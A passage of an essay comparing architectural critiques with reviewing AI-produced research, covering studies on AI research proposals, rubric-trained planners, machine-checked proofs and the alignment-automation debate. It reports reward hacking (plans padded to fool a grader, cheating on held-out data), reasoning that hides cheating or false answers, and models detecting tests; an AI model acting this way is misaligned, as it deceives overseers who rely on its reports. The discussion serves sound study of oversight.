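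Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the data but not the method itself. A group of 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing who had thought of the idea. These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
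|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure as proposals and lower on every measure as finished projects. With so few projects, the final differences could be chance. The drop in scores is much firmer evidence, because the AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones on all four measures. The human ideas also went from being judged as proposals to being judged as papers, which is a different task, and they kept their scores on everything except the overall rating. People with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers rated the quality of the code equally, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain a drop of nearly two points.

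The reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were too high. Many reviewers of the proposals assumed that the method would work. One wrote that "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", the project would deserve a place at any conference. Nobody could have known the results yet, but reviewers of the finished papers also complained about missing comparisons with established methods and about the cost of computing. Hardly any reviewers of the proposals raised these two problems, though a careful reader could have spotted both.

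One AI-generated proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save money and time, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers replaced human raters in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. A proposal is a virtual world in Schön's sense, and like Quist's drawing of the terraces, it can leave out the cost of carrying out the plan. But Si and colleagues got the same result without those six ideas, so impractical plans for human raters explain only part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

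The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so a reviewer who picked the most exciting proposals would have done worse than one who picked at random. All the ideas were about how to word instructions to a language model, and the AI that wrote them is now old. A newer model would probably produce better ideas, but it might also write more persuasive proposals, and we can't tell from the study which effect would be larger.

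### Predicting which idea will win

A reviewer who can't tell how good an idea is might still be able to tell which of two is better, as in comparative judgement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by asking experts to compare pairs of methods from published papers. The methods in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and the experts had to predict which one had done better on most of the tests in the paper.

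Twenty-five researchers, five specialists on each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority view among each topic's five specialists was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about what chance would give. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate specialist on each topic, and those five people were right 60 per cent of the time. That isn't evidence of skill either, because with about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people tossing coins would usually do at least as well.

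The experts' predictions matched the majority on their pair 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69 per cent of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more than that.

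When the method with more complicated mathematics was worse, the experts often chose it anyway, much as a design jury might prefer the project with better drawings. An AI can add equations to a proposal with almost no effort.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs to make these predictions, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs, seven more than the experts, though that lead could be luck. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Before this training, the model did no better than chance, so the results of experiments must contain some regularity that a person could in principle learn. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that experts hadn't learned it because they see the results of the ideas they choose to try, usually months later, and seldom find out what would have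 happened with the ones they rejected.

### Do reviewers agree about AI-written proposals?

In some fields, nobody can look up which proposal was better. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, studied one such field, AI safety research, where a proposal may concern risks from systems that don't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, with four judging each set.

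Two researchers who independently judged the same pair of proposals agreed on which was better 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. To see whether this had helped, Baig and colleagues compared each person's revised preferences with those of the two researchers in the other conversation. This is a good check because people who have just talked to each other may agree only out of politeness.

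Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only for researchers who said they were strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent. When a strongly confident researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83 per cent, though on just 19 comparisons. Confidence was therefore some guide to whether others would agree, but there is no way to tell from it whether the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

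Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and used an AI to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6 per cent, both found the text confusing, and in 9 per cent, one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can clear up these problems, which accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Other disagreements were more like those between architects with different appreciative systems. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 21 per cent, they put different weights on importance, novelty and practicality.

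### Plans written to satisfy a rubric

If experts can't reliably predict which plan will succeed, one alternative is to write down what a good plan must contain and train an AI to include it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read thousands of published papers and extract from each a research goal and fifteen features that a valid plan for that goal should have. A second model cut each list to ten.

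Goel and colleagues then trained a third model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans for these goals. An untrained copy of the same model graded each plan using the rubric, which was hidden from the model in training. For each rubric item, the grader looked for faults such as vagueness or poor justification, and the reward was the share of items with no faults. They limited plans to 750 words because longer plans are likely to touch on more items and AI judges tend to favour length.

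One of their goals is to develop a fully automated way to improve the instructions that tell AI models how to use software tools. The first item on its rubric is that the method must be fully automated, which a plan can satisfy by repeating the question. Later items test things the goal didn't mention, such as when the system should stop rewriting. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise rubrics of this kind because a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They found that between 12 and 34 per cent of the criteria in existing collections leaked into the question. They reduced this to under 4 per cent by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments.

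Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to compare the plans a model produced for 100 goals before and after training. Three researchers assessed the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The researchers preferred the trained model's plan 70 per cent of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of ten. They also considered 84 per cent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

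The experts' answers to narrower questions were less uniform. They preferred the trained model's plan in 77 per cent of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73 per cent on which plan would lead to better results, but in only 44 per cent on how clear it was to carry out and 36 per cent on feasibility. They expected better research from plans that looked harder to carry out. Their prediction about results may be unreliable, because Si's reviewers got the same kind of prediction wrong and nobody carried out these plans either.

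The experts were also lenient with the rubric, generally marking an item as satisfied even if the plan dealt with it imperfectly. A related test shows how much a rubric score can depend on the writing. A strict AI grader found that summaries of what the original researchers had done satisfied 24 per cent of the items, while plans by a small trained model satisfied 30 per cent. The summaries scored lower because they were vague and left out details that the rubric required, not because the published work was worse than the plans.

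Goel and colleagues also found that their model was learning to write plans that suited its grader. After about 120 rounds of training, the grader's scores kept rising, but on some of the guidelines a stronger model's scores no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker grader, so Goel and colleagues used the version from round 100. Students who design for a critic's taste do something similar, though the model needed no intention to deceive, because training rewarded it for adding details. The same details might impress a hurried human reviewer, but Goel and colleagues didn't test that.

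### When the maker is better than the reviewer

So far, the reviewers have been experts who could have written plans at least as good as the AI's. On some tasks this is no longer true. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with 24 recruited experts on eight research problems, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. To separate good judgement from good programming, they had each model or expert decide which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on a single specialised chip.

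The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A result that took the expert 40 hours of computing would therefore take the model about 17. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

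A reviewer who designs worse experiments than the maker can't reasonably reject a plan just because they would have done something else. If Petra had graded Quist's terraces against her own first layout, she would have marked down the better design. In TasteVal, nobody had to judge the plans, because every problem had a score calculated from data that the model or expert hadn't seen. Even someone who couldn't have designed any of the experiments could see from the score who had done better.

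The models also benefited from seeing a closely related score after each experiment, which they could use to choose the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems and let Opus 5.0, an earlier model, try again. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts, who always had the score, might also have done worse without it. When a reviewer reads a plan for a new kind of research, there is usually no score for either side to consult.

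Someone needs to check how the maker got a score, even a good one. An AI auditor read the records of every attempt, and people confirmed what it flagged. A third of the rule-breaking submissions involved training on data the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, which a reviewer couldn't have learned from the scores alone.

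Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest experts began by repeating an experiment without changing anything, to see how much the result varied by luck, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A reviewer less able than the model could spot this weakness by asking whether a gain would appear again in a second run.

An AI model that could say which of its own plans was best would help its reviewer. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models to read recent papers and propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time. The models ranked their proposals and predicted the results, and other AI agents then ran all 415, including the ones ranked last. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new.

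The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that it was the favourite more often than the experiment the model had written down first. This is compatible with the TasteVal result, because the models in TasteVal could learn from one experiment before choosing the next, whereas those in Kanke had to rank all five before seeing any results. The auditors were language models, so people might have valued different experiments.

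Each of Kanke's models had to set a threshold for success before its experiment ran. For example, four proposals tested whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random mistakes of the same size. Three required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. AI reviewers who read the evidence thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Someone who read only "pass" and "fail" would have thought the experiments disagreed.

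### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to removing the reviewer's disadvantage. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 unsolved problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). People would need a long time to read and check that many proofs, but proofs can also be written as computer code, which a program such as Lean can check.

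The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or elegant layout makes no difference. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can therefore rely on it, which isn't possible with a research plan or a building. If a manuscript comes without Lean code, somebody still has to read the argument.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), explains that a wrong sign broke an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Three withdrawals out of 722 is few, but that counts only the errors found by then. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean would not accept a proof that depended on one.

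Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person has to check that the statement in the code is the theorem the manuscript announces, because Lean would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. Lean accepts correct proofs of trivial and famous results alike. It also doesn't measure whether a reader will learn anything from the argument, and a correct proof may run to thousands of lines that explain very little.

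An association of professional mathematicians objected to the release on these grounds the next day. It said that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power, not scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted the statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it couldn't fix. That addresses errors, but the association's objection would apply even if all 722 manuscripts were correct. Whether anyone understands a proof may not matter to people who only need to use the theorem, but it matters a great deal to those who want to know why the theorem is true.

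After OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Howlett's article *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported accusations of research misconduct. A proof checker can't assess those accusations because they are about credit.

### Asking authors to explain their papers

People can now submit a correct and important paper that they don't understand. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, gives this as the main reason for the conference's new rules. The organisers worry about talks at which authors can't answer basic questions. They also expected more submissions than they could properly discuss, and more mediocre ones from people unfamiliar with the field's standards.

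STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list of submissions has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members if each paper is read only once.

The organisers limited each author to five papers and ended anonymous submission, partly because they think authors should be willing to stand behind their work. All submissions are public, so reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors may also use them if they disclose it. Every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result, why it matters and how the proof works.

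STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen, though an AI may help with the slides. The video can't correct the paper or supply a missing proof, and its production quality doesn't count. The organisers describe the paper as the main thing under review, and nobody has to watch the video. Yet a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

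This gives presentation a lot of influence, which is worrying given the evidence from design juries. Webster's critics were most generous to students who already talked like architects, and a reviewer may likewise mistake fluency for understanding. An author who understands a proof perfectly may explain it badly on camera, especially in a second language, while one who doesn't understand it could spend a week rehearsing an explanation that a language model wrote. A recorded talk is also easier to prepare for than a jury because nobody can interrupt it. STOC calls its rules experiments, and authors won't hear the committee's decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos helped reviewers tell which authors understood their proofs.

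Hiring committees have a similar problem judging a candidate's list of publications. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes junior researchers who don't know how a committee would value their work if it knew they hadn't come up with the proofs themselves, and senior colleagues who are just as unsure how to evaluate candidates.

Huiberts argues that Europe already has an answer to the current flood of AI-written proofs, which is to judge job candidates on three papers they choose. Britain's national evaluation of universities and the German and Dutch research funders consider only a few selected publications. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. These limits predate the flood and were meant to stop committees from counting papers instead of reading them. They suit the new problem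 because reading three papers leaves time for an interview, where a committee member can pick a step in the middle of a proof and ask the candidate why it is there.

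## Which parts of the crit carry over to reviewing AI work?

When a committee member asks a candidate why a particular step is in their proof, the exchange is close to a desk crit. Design schools developed the crit for human makers, usually less experienced than their critics, and some of its methods depend on that. Other methods need only an unfinished piece of work or a few independent critics, so they should be just as useful when the maker is an AI.

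### Looking before the work is finished

Interim reviews seem to help students because there is still time to change the design. Petra had spent a month on a shape that didn't fit the hill, but an AI can redraft a plan in minutes, so it has even more room to change. A reviewer who asks a model for an outline and reads it before any experiment runs can throw out a bad plan with almost no work lost.

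Knowing when to look is harder with AI work. A studio teacher can come round several times during a project, but an AI agent may go from a question to a finished paper overnight, so the reviewer has to decide in advance where it should stop for review. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests software that makes an AI point out its important decisions. But the AI would then be judging which decisions are important, and some important decisions look like details. When one AI tests another for bad behaviour, for example, it has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. Someone who reads only the final table of results can't tell whether a different choice would have changed the results.

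### Questioning the problem and its alternatives

Quist helped Petra most by rejecting the problem she had set herself. He could do this because he had his own view of what the site and the school needed. A reviewer may likewise know much more than an AI about a plan's purpose, because nobody included it in the instructions, even if the AI knows far more statistics. Reviewers also can't rely on a model to question its instructions. Baig and colleagues had models judge research proposals and found some evidence that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was set.

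Asking for rejected alternatives works in a studio partly because the alternatives are still there, on tracing paper on the desk. If a reviewer asks an AI afterwards what else it considered, the AI can make up weak alternatives that make its chosen plan look better. The reviewer should therefore ask for several complete plans before the AI recommends one. An architect can't build a second school to see whether the curved row would have been better, but a reviewer of AI work may be able to try a rejected plan, as Kanke did with the experiments that models had ranked last.

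Changing one assumption is like making a move on tracing paper. Suppose an AI plans a survey on the assumption that half the people it invites will reply. The reviewer changes that to a fifth and asks for the plan again. The number of invitations should rise to two and a half times the original. If it stays the same, the plan never depended on the assumption, even if the AI said it did.

Quist can see the consequences of a move in his drawing, whether or not he expected them. A language model can describe consequences that it never worked out, so the reviewer should have it redo the calculation in code that someone can run. Models also give different answers to the same request, so it is worth repeating the original request a few times to see how much the plan varies without any changes.

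### Critics who judge before they confer

Members of an architectural jury usually discuss a project in front of each other, so an early remark from a senior critic can influence everyone else. Asking critics to write down their opinions before the discussion keeps their errors more independent, whether a student or an AI made the project.

A panel works less well if the critics are AIs too. Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs from the preferences that their researchers held strongly after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the models tested scored within the range that guessing could produce. The researchers' figure is inflated because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which people were likely to agree. Even so,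 a panel that is short of experts in this field can't yet use models in their place.

### When the maker knows more than the critic

Quist could spot the fault in Petra's layout because he was a better designer than she was, but a reviewer of AI work may be less skilled than the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an extreme example in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* A large team of average online workers would probably judge a new result in string theory badly, even if someone split the job into small tasks and let them listen to AIs debating it. String theorists might do just as badly if an AI's physics went far enough beyond their own.

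Carlsmith also points out that a good explanation is weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable maker. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi because Bob doesn't seem clever enough to invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. When a student clearly explains a route through her building, a jury can reasonably infer that she has worked it out, but a language model can write a clear explanation of a route blocked by a wall.

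A critic who knows less than the plan's author can still ask what the plan is for and what result would show it had failed. For example, a school board that can't read a structural drawing can object that the gym is too small for the school's pupils.

### Reasons that came afterwards

Much of a desk crit is asking why, but Carlsmith mentions two findings that make an AI's answers to that question hard to trust. Researchers who traced the computations inside a model found that it worked backwards to decide what false answer to give, and its written reasoning did not reveal this. In another experiment, training a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating but did not stop it.

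People also give reasons that didn't lead to their decisions, like the teachers who chose a total mark and then divided it among the categories. A crit can still work when this happens because the critics have the work in front of them. They can judge whether five feet is a suitable height for a child's nook without knowing how Quist chose it. A reviewer can likewise treat an AI's reasons as claims about the plan that somebody can check. Changing an assumption and seeing whether the plan changes is a better way to find out what influenced it than asking the AI.

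### A maker that learns the critic's taste

Webster's most successful students knew what their critics liked, but they had only a few teachers and one term to learn from. AI developers train models on very large numbers of human ratings. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among the ones people don't notice.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers would notice 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' ratings removes 80 of those 90, leaving 20 errors. The work is much better, but reviewers now notice only half of the errors instead of nine in ten, and the same ten get through as before. Reviewers who find few faults may also start to trust the model more and read less carefully.

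Something similar may be happening in mathematics, where many authors now run their drafts through an AI before posting them. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. The search found major errors in 5.95 per cent of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.46 per cent) from August and September. The newer papers are probably better. But if their authors had already used a similar AI to remove the errors it could find, the search would also be less likely to detect the errors that remained.

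Schools get some protection against flattery by inviting an outside juror the student has never met. A developer could do the same by keeping some reviewers' opinions out of training and using them only to check the finished model. This would show whether the model had learned the habits of particular reviewers, but not whether it had learned to exploit a weakness that all reviewers share.

### 540 hours of criticism

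A crit is also slow. If three critics had each spent 15 minutes on each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, they would have needed about 540 hours in total, or four and a half weeks of full-time work each. Fifteen minutes is long enough to question the problem and one step of the argument, but not to check a difficult proof. If each critic spent a day on every paper, the review would take almost three years.

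Reviewers could save some time by starting with the papers that other papers depend on. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that a careful reading of one could have caught.

Conferences can handle larger numbers of papers because the people who write them can also review. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), Nitin Verma reports that the AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 authors. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members. Giving every submission three 15-minute crits would take each member about 47 minutes. A company that posts 722 papers written by a model adds hardly any reviewers. Verma adds that early-career researchers, who are overburdened, already do much of the reviewing without pay.

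AI could do some of the reviewing if its reviews are good enough. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged those human reviews to be unusually good. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT did some of the judging, and that the former editors who also compared the reviews hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Two earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite had conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT on 119 articles for a medical journal, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

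Li is more worried about requiring authors to answer every point, and describes an AI that raised more than 30 about one paper. A student can listen to 30 remarks and act on three, but an AI author could answer all 30 in a minute and leave a person to read the replies. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), Stephen Turner sensibly suggests that AI reviews can help to improve a paper, but an accountable editor, with human reviewers they trust, should decide whether to publish it. This is similar to the difference between a desk crit and a jury in design schools. Reviewers of AI research could likewise let other models criticise early drafts and save their own time for the final judgement.

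### Plans and findings

A plan is like a design in that a good result may justify it. If a new bus timetable gets people to work sooner and causes no other problems, city officials can keep it even if the planner's theory about traffic was wrong. Schön called this affirming a move. A research finding, however, has to be true, and liking it is no evidence that it is. City officials may be pleased to read that journeys became four minutes shorter, but they still have to check whether that happened.

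Some good design practices are therefore bad research practices. Quist could keep adjusting the classrooms until they fitted the hill, and a planner can change the buses in the same way. But an analyst has to report what the buses actually did. Removing awkward journeys from the data until the average falls doesn't shorten anyone's journey.

A plan for a study is a design for producing a finding. The reviewer can judge its cost and convenience by preference, as with a building, but a good study gives an answer that people can trust, even if it is unwelcome. If the reviewer approves of a study because it found something exciting, the AI learns to propose studies that do so, and some of those will be badly controlled. It is safer to ask before the study is run whether everyone would believe the answer whichever way it came out.

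### A desk crit of an invented plan

Suppose a clinic has 400 appointments a month, and patients miss 12 per cent of them. The manager asks an AI which wording of a text-message reminder would reduce missed appointments most. The AI proposes sending four wordings to 100 patients each for a month and then adopting the best one.

A nurse with some research training reviews the plan before the clinic sends any messages. She changes one assumption and asks what would happen if all four wordings worked equally well. The AI runs a simulation and finds that each group would miss about 12 appointments on average, but the worst group would typically miss about seven more than the best by chance alone. The study would therefore produce a convincing winner even if the wording made no difference.

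She then asks what else the AI could have proposed. It lists phone calls, small fines and a link in the message that lets patients move their appointment. The link makes her reconsider the problem. The harm to the clinic comes from empty slots, and if a patient cancels two days early, somebody on the waiting list can have the time. She asks the AI to plan a different study that counts empty slots with the ordinary reminder and with one that includes the link. Then she goes through Schön's five questions for judging a reframed problem.

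| Question | The nurse's answer |
|---|---|
| Can we solve the new problem? | Yes, if the link cuts empty slots from 12 to 8 per cent. The study would need about 1,760 appointments, or four and a half months |
| Do we like what we get? | Yes. The message is cheap and nobody has to pay a fine |
| Is the situation more coherent? | Yes. The manager had treated missed appointments and the waiting list as separate problems |
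| Does it fit our values and theories? | Yes. She thinks most patients miss appointments for practical reasons |
| Does it keep the inquiry moving? | Yes. The clinic now has to find out how quickly it can refill a slot |

The answer to the first question depends on a guess about how far the link will reduce empty slots. By asking the AI to change that one number, the nurse learns that if the link reduces empty slots only to 10 per cent, the clinic would need about 7,700 appointments, or 19 months, to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

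The plan has now passed all five questions, but the link could still make things worse. Some patients who would otherwise have turned up might use it to cancel the evening before, when it is too late for anyone else to take their place. The nurse also based several of her answers on her own preferences. A colleague who believes fines teach responsibility might reject the plan, and an AI responding to the nurse's dislike of fines might have left out a good argument for them. So she adds three things that Schön's questions don't cover.

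She has everyone record a prediction before the study begins. The AI predicts 8 per cent, she predicts 10, and the manager agrees to drop the link if the result is above 11. This prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that the real purpose was to please patients. In a design session, a standard that appears halfway through, like Quist's wish to protect the gallery, is often an improvement. In a study, a new standard can suggest a question for next time, but it can't turn a failed result into a success.

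The clinic then tries the link with 40 patients for a week. That is far too few patients to measure the link's effect, since about five slots would be empty anyway. But the staff discover that the booking system doesn't release cancelled slots until midnight, so nobody can refill a slot for the next morning. The written plan didn't mention the booking system. They fix it and start the main study.

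At the end, someone who had no part in the planning counts the empty slots without knowing which patients received the link. Another conversation with the same AI would be a weaker check, because it could easily repeat the original mistake. Suppose 12.1 per cent of slots are empty without the link and 8.4 per cent with it. The clinic then has a finding and a good reason to keep the link. If the AI's report adds that patients had been too embarrassed to cancel by phone, the nurse should remove that claim or ask for another study. The clinic can use the link whether or not the explanation is true, but a reader of the report might rely on it.

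### Can experts judge research that has no test?

The nurse could count empty slots, but researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, may have to judge whether a powerful new model is safe before anyone has seen it do harm. Some hope to hand much of this research to AI, and they disagree about whether expert review would be good enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

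In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues that people don't have to judge a superintelligence's work directly. They only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to understand this AI's work because alignment is their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher at their level can too.

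Carlsmith also supports this view by arguing that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve the problem by themselves must already believe that people can recognise a good solution when a colleague produces one. It would be odd if they lost that ability because the colleague was an AI. But Carlsmith notes that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may not have it for an AI, so they would have to examine its work more strictly.

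Leike also expects researchers to judge much of the work by testing it. They can already measure progress in several parts of the field, for example by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour in another. Elsewhere, they could let models try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those many times. Work at Anthropic in August 2026 supports relying on tests where progress can be measured. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also did better in a separate audit of longer conversations and still worked on a model four and a half times larger. These results would have given a reviewer who disliked the method on paper good reason to reconsider.

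The opposing view is that people often miss faults in the things they judge. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that if he investigated a random object in his house, such as his desk chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that he hadn't noticed but that made his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He thinks research delegated to AI will go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for. According to Wentworth, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy and so expects delegation to work.

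A commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features, not hidden faults. The commenter also thought Christiano's side was claiming only that checking a thing is easier than making one equally complex. That claim is plausible but doesn't settle the dispute, because checking a safety argument might take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still be more than the available experts can manage. Wentworth accepts that his claim about household goods would be hard to test, so his evidence is mainly an intuition about shopping.

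Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, make the more detailed case against relying on experts. They accept that scientists have often judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an aether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to drop the idea. Science recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them, but an overoptimistic verdict on an AI's safety might lead people to release it before anyone discovered the error.

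They also expect some AI mistakes to be unlike human ones. An AI might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the name that it is being tested. A reviewer who checked the statistics carefully might not think to check the file name.

Reviewers can reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper is sound. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, and each finding is three times as likely if the next model is safe as if it is secretly pursuing its own goal. A reviewer who started with even odds and treated the papers as independent would multiply the odds of safety by three ten times and conclude that the chance of a hidden goal was about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten papers rest on the same assumption about how models work, the last nine may add hardly anything to the first, and the chance would still be about 1 in 4. Ten careful reviewers who each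 read one paper would not see that the papers share an assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues consider better forms of expert review, including the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them over several rounds. They think these would help but probably not enough, because human judgement is limited. This is a forecast, since they don't measure how many errors a well-run panel would miss, and the errors they cite in current AI research are mostly still easy to catch.

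The two sides agree on a good deal. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, and doesn't know why. He thinks the damage is limited because decisions that call for taste take little of a researcher's time. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much depends on it. Quist needed only a moment to reject the contours as a source of order, and everything he drew afterwards followed from that. The final judgement that a model is safe, which is what mainly worries Bowkis and colleagues, could be just as quick.

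Carlsmith's position is between theirs. He is fairly confident about research that experiments or mathematics can check, and much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. Philosophers have long disagreed about the same questions. He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether an AI helps people find the ones they had missed.

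Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar contest, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Reviewers could finally be scored, because somebody would know where the errors were. If they missed most of the errors, that would be strong evidence against Leike's optimism. Finding them all would be weaker evidence for it, since errors an AI hides on request may be easier to find than errors that remain after years of training on reviewers' preferences.
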